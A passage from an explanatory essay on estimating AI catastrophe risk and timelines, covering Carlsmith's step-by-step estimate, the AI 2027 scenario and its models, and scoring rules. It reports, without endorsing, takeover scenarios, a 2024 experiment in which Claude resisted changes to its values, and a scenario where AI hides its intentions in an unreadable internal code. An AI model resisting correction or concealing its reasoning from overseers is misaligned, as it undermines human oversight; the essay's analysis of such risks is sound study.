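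Soares gave the same three steps 85%, 95% and 95%, for a total of 77%. When he then filled in the six-step version off the cuff, he got 69%. The longer version lowered his answer even though he was arguing against this effect, and he took this as a sign that his later figures were still too low.

The number of steps can't explain most of the gap between 5% and 77%, since both men also used three steps. Soares's figure is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for feasibility, 2.7 times for alignment difficulty, and nearly five times for the final step, from unsafe systems to catastrophe. Soares expects few "warning shots", accidents large enough to alarm the world but small enough to survive, because he thinks AI will pass quickly from causing limited damage to being able to kill everyone. He also expects governments to waste any warning they get, and cites their failure to ban dangerous virus research after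 COVID-19. Carlsmith found that example fairly compelling, but he pointed to the strong reactions to much smaller nuclear accidents such as Chernobyl, and thought an AI disaster that killed 50 million people could lead to research bans and intense international cooperation.

Soares also objected that Carlsmith requires many things to go wrong for a catastrophe but only one thing to go right for survival. One could instead argue that humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers take it seriously. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three, for instance if a mediocre research community solved an easy problem. This is a strong reply to the example, but critics similarly object that his own chain leaves out other routes to catastrophe.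 He answers them by arguing that nearly every story of an AI takeover includes his steps.

Carlsmith's broader defence is that some outcomes do need many separate things to happen, such as being struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. An analyst has to find the steps that an outcome requires and show what links them. Carlsmith agreed that he may have underestimated the link between AI causing a trillion dollars of damage and AI taking over completely, and was considering a higher estimate for disempowerment.

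### One chain, many answers

Open Philanthropy collected reviews of the report from a dozen people, Soares among them. The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same six steps to a group of superforecasters. The answers ranged very widely:

| Reviewer | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
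| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| Superforecasters (medians, May 2023) | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Joseph Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |

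The median of the twelve reviewers' totals lies between 2 and 3.5%, not far from the 1.6% produced by multiplying six probabilities of 50%. But Soares's 77% is more than three million times Thorstad's figure. People with strong views evidently don't feel they have to give middling probabilities, so many forecasters resist the temptation that Soares's rule describes.

Some of the totals are clearer examples of the fallacy. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall probability at 65%. He shared Soares's worry about the method and may have deliberately corrected for it. The superforecasters' medians multiply to 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they gave for the whole chain. The fallacy may not be the only cause of this gap, because the product of the medians generally differs from the median of each forecaster's own product.

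The breakdown is more informative than the totals. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about every step up to alignment difficulty, but their total was lower (1% compared with his 5%) because they expected people to contain the damage. Someone who saw only the totals would probably have guessed that they expected slower progress in AI. The superforecasters also doubted that a permanent loss of human power would count as a catastrophe, giving this 40% compared with Carlsmith's 95%. He regards that as largely an ethical question, and was less inclined to defer to forecasters on it.

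### The same total with different futures

A breakdown can also include more than one route to the same end. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, distinguish two routes to what they call doom, which is human extinction or permanent disempowerment. In their model, transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and then takes over the important decisions with probability p₂. With probability p₃ its goals are wrong from the start. If they are right at first, they may still go wrong later, and with probability p₄ the AI is "non-corrigible", so that nobody can put them right. Therefore

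p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four probabilities are 50%, the first term is 12.5% and the second is 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. Leaving out the later route would understate the risk by a third.

Growiec and Prettner fill in the formula for several imagined outlooks, loosely matched to totals that well-known people have given, and stress that the figures for the steps are their own. The formula also gives the chances of the futures without doom:

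| Outlook | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | No transformative AI | Transformative AI without a takeover | Takeover by AI that stays aligned | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Radically Agnostic" | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 50% | 25% | 6% | 19% |
| "Machines of Loving Grace" | 100%, 30%, 30%, 50% | 0% | 70% | 10.5% | 19.5% |
| "Grok Will Know Better" | 100%, 80%, 10%, 10% | 0% | 20% | 65% | 15% |

The top two rows have nearly the same risk of doom, but the most likely future is a world much like the present in one and a faster-growing economy under human control in the other. In the "Grok" outlook, a benevolent takeover and an explosion of wealth are more likely than all other outcomes combined. Preventing a takeover would remove the risk of doom in all three outlooks, but it would also give up a 65% chance of abundance under the "Grok" figures, compared with 6% under the agnostic ones.

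The model is still highly simplified. It counts every takeover by misaligned AI as doom and leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse by people. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that including these two risks would raise the total.

Complete ignorance doesn't produce a unique probability of doom here either. The tree has five end points, two of which are doom, so weighting the end points equally makes doom 40% likely. Weighting the branches at each fork equally made it 19%.

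Longer lists can move the answer even further. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe many impressive futures that fall short of transformative AGI, such as one in which AI matches human intelligence but costs too much to use widely. If a writer lists 22 futures for 2043 and transformative AGI arrives in only two, equal weights give it a 9% chance. Another writer could group the failures into two broad futures and describe twenty kinds of success, which would make the chance 91%. Both lists could cover every possibility without overlap. The experiments on partition dependence suggest that such lists influence people even when nobody tells them to weight the entries equally.

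### What has changed by late 2026

Carlsmith wrote before ChatGPT existed, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote when it was only months old. Evidence since then, including the 2026 METR and FrontierMath results, has changed the probabilities of the steps about AI's abilities most. Growiec and Prettner list estimates for the arrival of transformative AI that range from 2027 to 2047, including a Metaculus median of 2032 in April 2026. These dates are all well before 2070, so Carlsmith's 65% for feasibility now looks low. His 80% for incentives also looks low, since companies already build systems that plan and act for hours at a time.

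The evidence on alignment difficulty is more mixed. In 2021 Carlsmith was unsure how often AI systems would pretend to be safe, which he considered a fairly specific behaviour. Growiec and Prettner cite a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude resisted changes to its values. That makes deception a more realistic concern, but researchers' tests exposed the behaviour, as Carlsmith had expected tests to do. An experiment on one model also can't show how much harder safe systems are to build than unsafe ones.

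AI has never caused more than $1 trillion in damage or disempowered humanity, and better test scores are little help in predicting how the world would respond to a serious AI accident. Whether humanity's loss of power would be a catastrophe depends partly on values, so progress in AI doesn't change the estimate for that step.

The algorithm and learning steps toward transformative AGI by 2043 have become more likely. If both were certain, the total would rise to 1.7%, above the "<1%" in the paper's title. The LEAP experts' answers in 2026 imply a chance of very roughly 40% for AGI by 2050, but the question they answered had no limit on hourly cost and did not require robots. Without the steps on cost, robots and mass production, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate would be 9%. So the disagreement is partly about whether AI will have the ability at all and partly about whether it will be cheap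 and plentiful.

The outlook for robots has changed less. The passage of time has slightly raised the chance of avoiding a derailing war. If the 30% risk were spread evenly over twenty years, three years without such a war would raise that chance from 70% to about 74%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect the danger to grow as AGI gets closer, in which case the increase would be smaller.

Running costs remain the hardest step to update because we can't tell from the price of today's AI what it would cost to automate the work that AI still can't do. They also matter more than any other step. Even if success on algorithms and learning were certain, the combined probability would reach 10% only if costs were also certain to fall below $25 an hour.

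## AI 2027 and the weight of a single detailed path

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who both reviewed Carlsmith's six-step estimate, later worked with three colleagues to describe one complete path, month by month, rather than estimate the chance of each step towards an outcome. Their scenario, AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025), follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company. In February 2027 China steals one of its models. In March OpenBrain builds a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. AI then speeds up AI research so much that by December one system is far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

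In October 2027, a leaked memo warns that OpenBrain's AI may be working against the company, and a committee of company and government representatives must decide whether to slow down. The story then splits into two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain switches to a safer design and people stay in control.

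### How likely the team thought it was

The AI Futures Project called AI 2027 its "best guess" and also "one of many possible futures". Kokotajlo told the Lawfare podcast that the scenario seemed like the most likely future to the team, but the real one would probably be quite different in many ways.

In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that he and his co-authors wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On the broad questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned and how far the government would get involved, they chose what they considered most likely. They then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. For example, they gave the AI a specific goal that Lifland recalls thinking had perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being right.

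They also avoided writing down only the likeliest event for each month. Lifland gives the example of a very strange event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. The best guess for each month is that it won't happen, but the chance of it happening at least once in five years is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰, or 84%. A story made only of monthly best guesses would therefore be too uneventful, and Lifland thinks their story probably still was.

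The team ranked the two endings but gave no percentages when explaining them. It wrote the race ending first, as the most plausible continuation. It then looked for the most likely way people could remain in control, so the slowdown ending is a best guess conditional on success. Lifland says that team members' exact probabilities differ. The team included a second ending partly because a single one might have made it look too confident. But two endings can also suggest even odds, which nobody on the team claimed.

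### The likeliest year and the median year

The 2027 in the title was the team's modal year, the year it considered most likely for the breakthrough. The team's medians, the dates by which it saw a 50% chance, were later. Scott Alexander, who rewrote the scenario in a livelier style, reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and because changing the story "would be annoying". Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

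These descriptions can all fit one set of beliefs. Suppose a forecaster gives the following probabilities for the arrival of superhuman AI:

| Arrival | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 6% |
| 2027 | 14% |
| 2028 | 12% |
| 2029 | 10% |
| 2030 | 8% |
| Later or never | 50%, with less than 8% in any one year |

The modal year for AI's arrival is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. There is a 20% chance of arrival by the end of 2027, which leaves 80% for slower futures. The mode is earlier than the median because AI could arrive only a little before 2027 but could arrive decades after it. Which group of outcomes ranks as most likely also depends on how finely the forecaster divides the possibilities, as it does with paths.

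Building a story from the most likely length of each stage makes the date earlier still. Suppose a path has two independent stages, each with a 40% chance of taking one year, a 30% chance of taking two and a 30% chance of taking three. One year is the most likely length for each stage, so the story would take two years in total, which has only a 16% chance. The most likely total is four years, at 33%.

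### How the simulations produced the dates

The dates came partly from computer models that Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) used in *Timelines Forecast* to predict when a superhuman coder would arrive. Like the economic models of emissions, these run many times with randomly drawn inputs, and each run produces an arrival date.

Lifland and Jurkovic's first model extends METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. In March 2025, the best AI could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability. They estimated that this length was doubling every 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months. They disagreed about how long the tasks would have to be before an AI that could complete them counted as a superhuman coder. Jurkovic's median estimate was a month and a half of work, and Lifland's was ten years, because he thought METR's tasks were easier than real ones.

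The shape of the growth matters even more than this disagreement. Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doubling time would stay constant, 45% that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and 10% that each would take 10% more. With shrinking doubling times, *n* doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 months.

This total can never exceed 45 months, so the task length becomes infinite before the end of 2028. Counting 2,000 working hours to a year and leaving out the model's other inputs, the two main cases compare as follows:

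| Task length needed | Doublings | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic's median) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland's median) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's 80% range) | 23 | 104 months | 41 months |

In the last column, making the requirement 120 times harder delays the superhuman coder by only four months. The full model also adds time for AI to become cheap and fast enough, subtracts a little because companies have better AI than they release, and speeds everything up as AI begins to help with research.

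The second model starts from the date when AI reaches the ceiling of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and adds the months needed to close the gaps between those tasks and real work. For example, Lifland's median estimate was six months for learning to work without ready-made tests and three for handling large codebases. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch also supplied estimates for this model.

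| Superhuman coder, median and 80% range | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-length model, April 2025 | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | – |
| RE-Bench model, April 2025 | 2028 (2025–after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026–after 2050) |
| Overall judgment, April 2025 | 2030 (2026–after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027–after 2050) |

Each forecaster's overall judgment is later than his models' results because it allows for things the models leave out. But even these judgments are conditional, because the whole forecast assumes no war, pandemic, government slowdown or serious supply disruption.

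### Objections to the model

FutureSearch's estimates already differed from the AI 2027 scenario. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* points out that a team of AI agents must also decide which approach to try, divide the work and combine the results. It adds that forecasters using a model find it hard to consider every factor.

The blogger titotal, who later explained the error in the LEAP survey, published a long critique of the models behind AI 2027. It mainly criticized the curve in which each doubling takes less time than the last, for which titotal found hardly any empirical support. *The practical value of flawed models* defends using imperfect models but also questions this curve. Its writer had already set the probability of such growth to about zero when trying out the code.

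Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that the curve has a conceptual basis. Someone who can manage a project lasting a hundred years needs few new skills for one lasting five hundred, whereas going from one-minute to five-minute tasks may require many. Lifland also argues that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, and that steady doubling would never get it there. This is a reasonable argument that growth must speed up at some point, but it does not show that it had already begun to do so in 2025, or that 10% is the right rate. They conceded that without the assumption of accelerating growth, a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 would be much less likely, though its probability would still be above 10% on their other assumptions.

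Other readers complained that so many inputs came from intuition that the team might as well have drawn the graph by hand. Lifland accepted that having so many adjustable inputs was a reason to distrust the model, but he considered it the least bad one available. Its results had also helped persuade Kokotajlo to move his median to 2028. In December 2025, Lifland and Jurkovic added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment".

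Some of the errors were plain mistakes, including a bug in the second model that exaggerated how much AI would speed up its own development and shifted the median by about nine months. A widely shared graph also showed a curve that the model did not typically produce. The team corrected the graph and paid titotal $500. Lifland's revised models of May 2025 had medians of 2029 and 2030, two years later than the originals, but still put the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 at roughly 25 to 40%.

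### Why the likeliest path can be improbable

Fixing the model would make its dates more reliable, but it would not make the full story probable. Suppose the story has ten turning points, and each outcome it describes has a 70% chance, given the earlier ones. The probability of the whole path is then 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%.

If the odds at each turn don't depend on the earlier turns, this is still the most likely single path. Each path that departs from it at exactly one turn has a probability of 1.2%. But there are ten such paths, with a combined probability of 12%, so exactly one departure is four times as likely as none. The most likely number of departures is three, at 27%, spread over 120 paths with about 0.2% each. Kokotajlo could therefore call the scenario the most likely future and still expect the real one to differ from it in many ways, without contradicting himself.

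Links between the turning points can make the path more probable, as the candidate's hidden strength did for passing all six stages. Lifland expects such links, arguing that if AI needs relatively little computing power to automate coding, it will probably also need relatively little to get from there to superintelligence. But the invented details make the complete story less probable, and a single detail with a 10 to 20% chance reduces its probability at least fivefold.

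Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* examines Anthropic's similarly fast prediction and puts the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. That figure covers every path that gets there by then, whether or not it includes a theft by China or a leaked memo.

### What a detailed path is good for

AI Futures Project justifies the exercise by comparing it to the US military gaming out a conflict over Taiwan. By working out a full scenario, the team noticed questions and connections it had missed, and sometimes a possibility came to seem more or less likely. Lifland says, for example, that the team tried for a while to write an ending in which the world gains enough time to solve a really difficult alignment problem, but everything it wrote seemed politically unrealistic. These attempts taught the team something about the difficulty of reaching a good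 outcome that a percentage would not have shown.

The story also gives critics specific claims to reject. They can name the month where they think it first goes wrong and write their own continuation. The team offered prizes for the best alternatives.

Lifland also values scenarios because they reach a wide audience and make the danger feel more real than abstract arguments do. But detail also makes people overestimate a story's probability.

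A dated story also gives forecasters something to compare events against. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes a method of writing a concrete trajectory, waiting, checking whether events are roughly on track and at what speed, and then adjusting the forecast. This can work even when the original path was improbable, as long as the measured trends matter in many other futures too.

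### Progress at about two thirds of the predicted pace

The team estimated that in 2025 the quantities it had predicted moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It calculated a multiplier for each prediction, with 1 for progress on schedule and 0.5 for progress half as fast, and then averaged the multipliers by category. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, and the team did not want that subject to dominate.

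| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions were correct, although the team admitted that some were easy to make or already true at publication. The team had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of at most two months.

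The grade for task lengths depends heavily on which forecast they are compared with. They advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the model that matches the scenario's dates, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in the mistaken graph. AI's contribution to research scored badly because, according to AI Futures Project, the team had overestimated it at the start of 2025, before METR published a trial in which programmers worked more slowly with AI tools. By the end of the year, the contribution was about where the team had first assumed it began.

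At 65% of the scenario's pace, the change from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow, which moved the dates to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026 it estimated the pace at nearer 75%, which would mean roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028 before allowing for slower growth.

These percentages measure speed, not the path's probability or the share of it that has come true. A pace of 65% is evidence against the story's dates but only weak evidence about its later events. If the first two of the ten turning points go as described, the probability of the full path rises from 2.8% to 0.7⁸, or 5.8%. But the probability of every other path that starts with the same two turns also roughly doubles, so the story becomes no more likely relative to them. The theft, the rapid self-improvement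 and the committee's decision are all set in 2027, so no result from 2025 can confirm them.

### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the two forecasters' medians for artificial general intelligence:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
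| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In late 2025 and early 2026, several newspapers compared the old modal year, 2027, with the new medians. This exaggerated the change. Kokotajlo's median had moved two to three years since publication.

In April 2026 AI Futures Project reported that its forecasters' timelines had reversed direction and moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. An automated coder exists once an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software. The dates in the table are for general intelligence, a later milestone, so they are not directly comparable with these.

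*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved the dates slightly earlier again. Its forecasts are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. Suppose there is a 70% chance that nobody deliberately slows development, and that any slowdown would delay the automated coder beyond mid-2028. A 50% conditional probability that the automated coder arrives by then becomes 35% overall.

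### AI as a normal technology

In the same month as *AI 2027*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University published the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which describes a much slower path. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. They think AI's abilities may improve quickly, but that organisations will adopt the technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more of people's work to consist of supervising AI. They consider estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe too poorly founded to guide policy, and prefer measures that would help across many futures.

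Their essay has no monthly dates and fits a vast number of detailed histories. Comparing its probability with that of the full *AI 2027* story would be misleading, because the less detailed account would have a large advantage whatever the evidence. It is fairer to compare the broad class of futures in which AI automates AI research by about 2030 and superintelligence soon follows with the broad class in which AI's effects spread over decades. Some futures belong to neither class. For instance, AI research might become automated without producing superintelligence.

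In November 2025, members of both teams published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, and that strong AGI would not be one if it arrived and spread soon. They also expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, but accepted that it might still fail at mundane tasks. The teams disagree mainly about whether strong AGI is close and whether AI research can speed itself up enough to produce it.

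### Evidence that separates the two

Both sides expect high benchmark scores, so the scores can do little to show which side is right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* makes a similar point about forecasters in general. Someone may expect human-level AI to arrive late without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because she thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to how close it is. Revenue is also ambiguous, because a very useful normal technology would make a lot of money too. In a comment on Second Thoughts, one of the graders noted that revenue had moved further ahead of the scenario's prediction since the grading.

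The effect of AI on the speed of AI research is a better test. In the scenario, AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast in January 2027. A measured tripling would be hard to reconcile with the slower path. The evidence would favour Narayanan and Kapoor if AI kept improving at coding while research as a whole barely sped up, or if hospitals and banks took many years to adopt capable systems.

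Bayes' rule gives the size of the change. In its odds form,

new odds = old odds × P(evidence | fast path) / P(evidence | slow path).

The fraction on the right is called the likelihood ratio. Suppose a forecaster considers the slow class four times as likely as the fast one, so that her odds for the fast class are 1 : 4. She thinks a reliable study by the end of 2027 has a 60% chance of finding a tripled research pace if the world is on a fast path and a 5% chance if it is on a slow one. These illustrative figures give the following results:

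| Evidence | Chance on fast path | Chance on slow path | Likelihood ratio | New odds, fast to slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The study finds a tripled pace | 60% | 5% | 12 | 3 : 1 |
| The study finds no such speed-up | 40% | 95% | 0.42 | 1 : 9.5 |
| AI masters another benchmark | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 1 : 3.6 |

Her ranking would reverse if the pace tripled, but would hardly change if a model mastered another benchmark. Odds of 3 to 1 mean a 75% probability for the fast class only if she has ruled out all other futures. Otherwise, they give only the relative probabilities of the two classes.

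Such a study would be difficult. Even for coding alone, Kokotajlo's median estimate in August 2026 was that AI doubles the speed of the work, but his rough lower bound was a speed-up of only 4%. The two camps would also need to agree on the likelihoods before seeing the result, since either could otherwise claim to have expected it. A forecaster who sees a second study of the same companies cannot simply multiply by 12 again, because both studies may reflect the same underlying speed-up.

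The way AI systems reason could help indicate which of the two endings is more likely. In the scenario, they switch to an internal code that people can't read, which helps the misaligned AI hide its intentions. The AI Futures Project expects a more hopeful outcome if the systems that first automate AI research still think in mostly honest English, because researchers could then notice misalignment much more easily.

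## What can be checked when a path is taken only once

The target date of the French nuclear ranking has passed, but those of most of the other forecasts have not. *AI 2027* places its superhuman coder in 2027, the LEAP panel will vote at the end of 2030, and the emissions scenarios run to 2100. Each forecast can then be checked against only one outcome. If a path with a stated probability of 30% happens, the 30% may have been right or far too low, because a single outcome can disprove only a probability of 0% or 100%.

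### One event in two reference classes

Forecasters often start from a base rate, the share of similar past cases that ended the same way. The rate depends on which cases they count as similar. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) had to make this choice in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, when they studied forecasts of which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. In 1988 they listed 21 candidates, and three of these (India, Pakistan and North Korea) did so within 25 years. Iran was on the list, so its base rate would be 3/21, or 14%. If the comparison is instead with all of the roughly 200 states in the world, its base rate would be 3/200, or 1.5%.

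A narrower class is more relevant but has fewer members. The study gives five examples of states with an active weapons programme, and two of them went nuclear, which would make Iran's rate 40%. The narrowest class contains only Iran, so it has no rate until the forecast's end date.

The philosopher Alan Hájek argues that this reference class problem affects every account of probability, not just the one that defines it as a frequency. Someone who treats the figure as a degree of belief still needs a reason to start from 14% rather than 1.5%. Hájek answers that conditional probabilities are the basic quantities, so Iran has one probability given that it is a suspect and another given only that it is a state. This removes the contradiction, but a planner still has to decide which condition to use.

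### Knight, Keynes and the weight of evidence

Some economists concluded that many events have no usable probability. In 1921 Frank Knight separated risk, which people can measure, from uncertainty, which they can't because each situation is too unlike the others. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1937 that roulette and life expectancy are at most moderately uncertain, but that there is no scientific basis for calculating probabilities for the price of copper in twenty years or for when a new invention will become obsolete.

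Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, in *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability*, add that a probability doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. They use an example by Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin, in which Miss Julie can bet on three tennis matches. She knows the players in the first match well and expects it to be very close. She knows nothing about the players in the second. In the third, she knows that a professional is playing an amateur, but not which is which. She gives each player a 50% chance in all three matches, yet many people in her place would bet only on the first.

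The matches differ in what Keynes called evidential weight. Derbyshire and colleagues define it as how complete the relevant evidence is. New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it normally adds weight. Weight can fall, though, if someone discovers there is more to know than they had realised.

They propose using weight in a common type of scenario planning, where a team picks the two most uncertain factors and writes one scenario for each combination of their extreme values. A mining company, for example, might combine electric car sales of 20 or 100 million with an interest rate of −2% or 15%. The team would judge each factor's weight by how much of the evidence on it is conclusive, how much is incomplete, and how much room is left for influences nobody has imagined. It would then build the scenarios around the two factors with the lowest weight.

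This would show the company where it knows least, but not which of the four scenarios is most likely, so weight can't replace probability when the company has to choose between two expensive precautions. Weight is also at least as hard to check as probability. Two planners may disagree about how much they have both failed to imagine, and the eventual car sales will not settle their disagreement.

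A forecaster can express part of the same idea by stating how much she expects her probability to change. Julie's 50% for the third match will change to nearly 0 or 100% once she learns which player is the professional, while her 50% for the first will probably stay about the same until play begins.

### Pooling forecasts of unlike events

Wright and Goodwin argue in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability* that nobody can measure the calibration of a probability for a unique event, so any bias in it will go unnoticed. They recommend scenario planning without probabilities for such events.

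If an analyst gives a one-time event a 10% probability, the outcome can't show whether that probability was right. But calibration is a property of a forecaster or a method, so she can check it across hundreds of forecasts, even if the events are unrelated and each can happen only once. She can collect all the events to which she gave a 10% probability, such as a coup, a merger or a drought. If she is well calibrated, about a tenth of them will have happened.

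Pooling forecasts on different subjects can hide errors that cancel out. A forecaster whose probabilities are too high for coups and too low for droughts may look well calibrated overall. Her record also supports a forecast about AI in 2050 only if her skill carries over to that subject and to forecasts that far ahead. Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on precise, short-term questions may not carry over.

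Calibration is also not enough. Someone who knew that 14% of the candidates would acquire nuclear weapons could give each a 14% probability and be perfectly calibrated, but these forecasts wouldn't show that Pakistan was more likely to acquire them than Sweden. Scoring rules reward both calibration and the ability to tell cases apart.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score is the squared distance between a forecast f and the outcome x, where x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

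Brier score = (f − x)².

The logarithmic score is −ln f if the event happens and −ln(1 − f) if it doesn't. Lower scores are better under both rules.

| Forecast | Brier score if it happens | Brier score if it doesn't | Log score if it happens | Log score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.61 | 0.01 |
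| 0% | 1 | 0 | Infinite | 0 |

Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. If she believes the probability is p and states f, her expected Brier score is (f − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when f equals p. If she believes the probability is 10%, stating 10% gives an expected score of 0.09, and rounding down to zero gives 0.10.

The Brier and logarithmic rules differ most on rare events. When an unlikely event happens, the Brier score penalizes a 1% forecast only slightly more than a 10% forecast, while the logarithmic rule penalizes it twice as much. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of zero and it happens, the logarithmic penalty is infinite, and so is the forecaster's average penalty from then on. Tetlock and colleagues therefore recommend the logarithmic rule for catastrophes, because society badly wants forecasters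 not to miss them.

### How many events it takes

Even a proper score needs many events to separate two similar forecasters. Suppose one gives 5% to each of a series of independent events, the other gives 10%, and 5% is right. Each event that fails to happen multiplies the odds in favour of the first forecaster by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. Each event that happens multiplies them by 0.05/0.10, which halves them. On average, the logarithm of the odds rises by

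0.95 × ln(0.95/0.90) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.10) ≈ 0.0167

per event. Odds of 20 to 1 have a logarithm of about 3.0, so reaching them takes about 3.0/0.0167, or 180 events.

Luck can easily make the test inconclusive. Nine of the 180 events should happen, but if twelve do, the odds favor the better forecaster by only about 2 to 1. Larger differences between forecasters take far fewer events to detect, and about six are enough to tell a 5% forecaster from a 50% forecaster.

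A participant in one of Tetlock's projects estimates in *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* that it takes around 100 questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Paths of development provide far fewer questions. The French experts judged six events on one continent, and because those events influenced one another, they provided even less evidence than six independent events would have.

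### What the tournaments found

Forecasting tournaments supply the missing numbers by asking many short questions. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project won a tournament begun in 2011 by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The questions had clear criteria and covered topics such as whether a ruler would fall or what a commodity would cost. The project assigned its forecasters to different experimental conditions to learn what improved accuracy, and they could update each forecast until the answer was known. According to *Research summary prediction polling*, the project's best method gave the correct outcome a probability above 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts on 200 questions.

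That is good evidence of skill at short range, but it doesn't measure calibration, because a forecast of 51% counts as much as one of 99%. The daily forecasts also include those from a question's last days, when the answer was presumably often easier to see.

Evidence over longer periods is much more limited. Tetlock and colleagues used answers from 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, who judged the chance that each candidate country would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also answered 40 questions about border changes and secession. They spent about a minute on each country.

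Specialists in nuclear proliferation had an average Brier score of 0.034 across the three periods, compared with 0.057 for the other participants. They also beat a rule that gave every candidate the true base rate, which nobody could have known in advance. The two groups were about equally well calibrated, but the specialists were better at distinguishing countries that would go nuclear from those that would not. Their average 25-year forecasts for India, Pakistan and North Korea were between 71% and 75%, while the non-specialists' were between 51% and 54%. But the specialists also gave Iran 52%, and it had not gone nuclear by 2022. On borders and secession, specialists did no better than the others (0.097 compared with 0.092).

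For some subjects, people can rank outcomes well 25 years ahead. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), measures how well the forecasts ranked events. The score is the chance that forecasters had given a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that did not, so guessing scores 50%. Proliferation specialists scored 98% at five years and 97% at 25. The other participants' scores fell from 93% to 89%, and scores on border changes fell from 86% to 75%.

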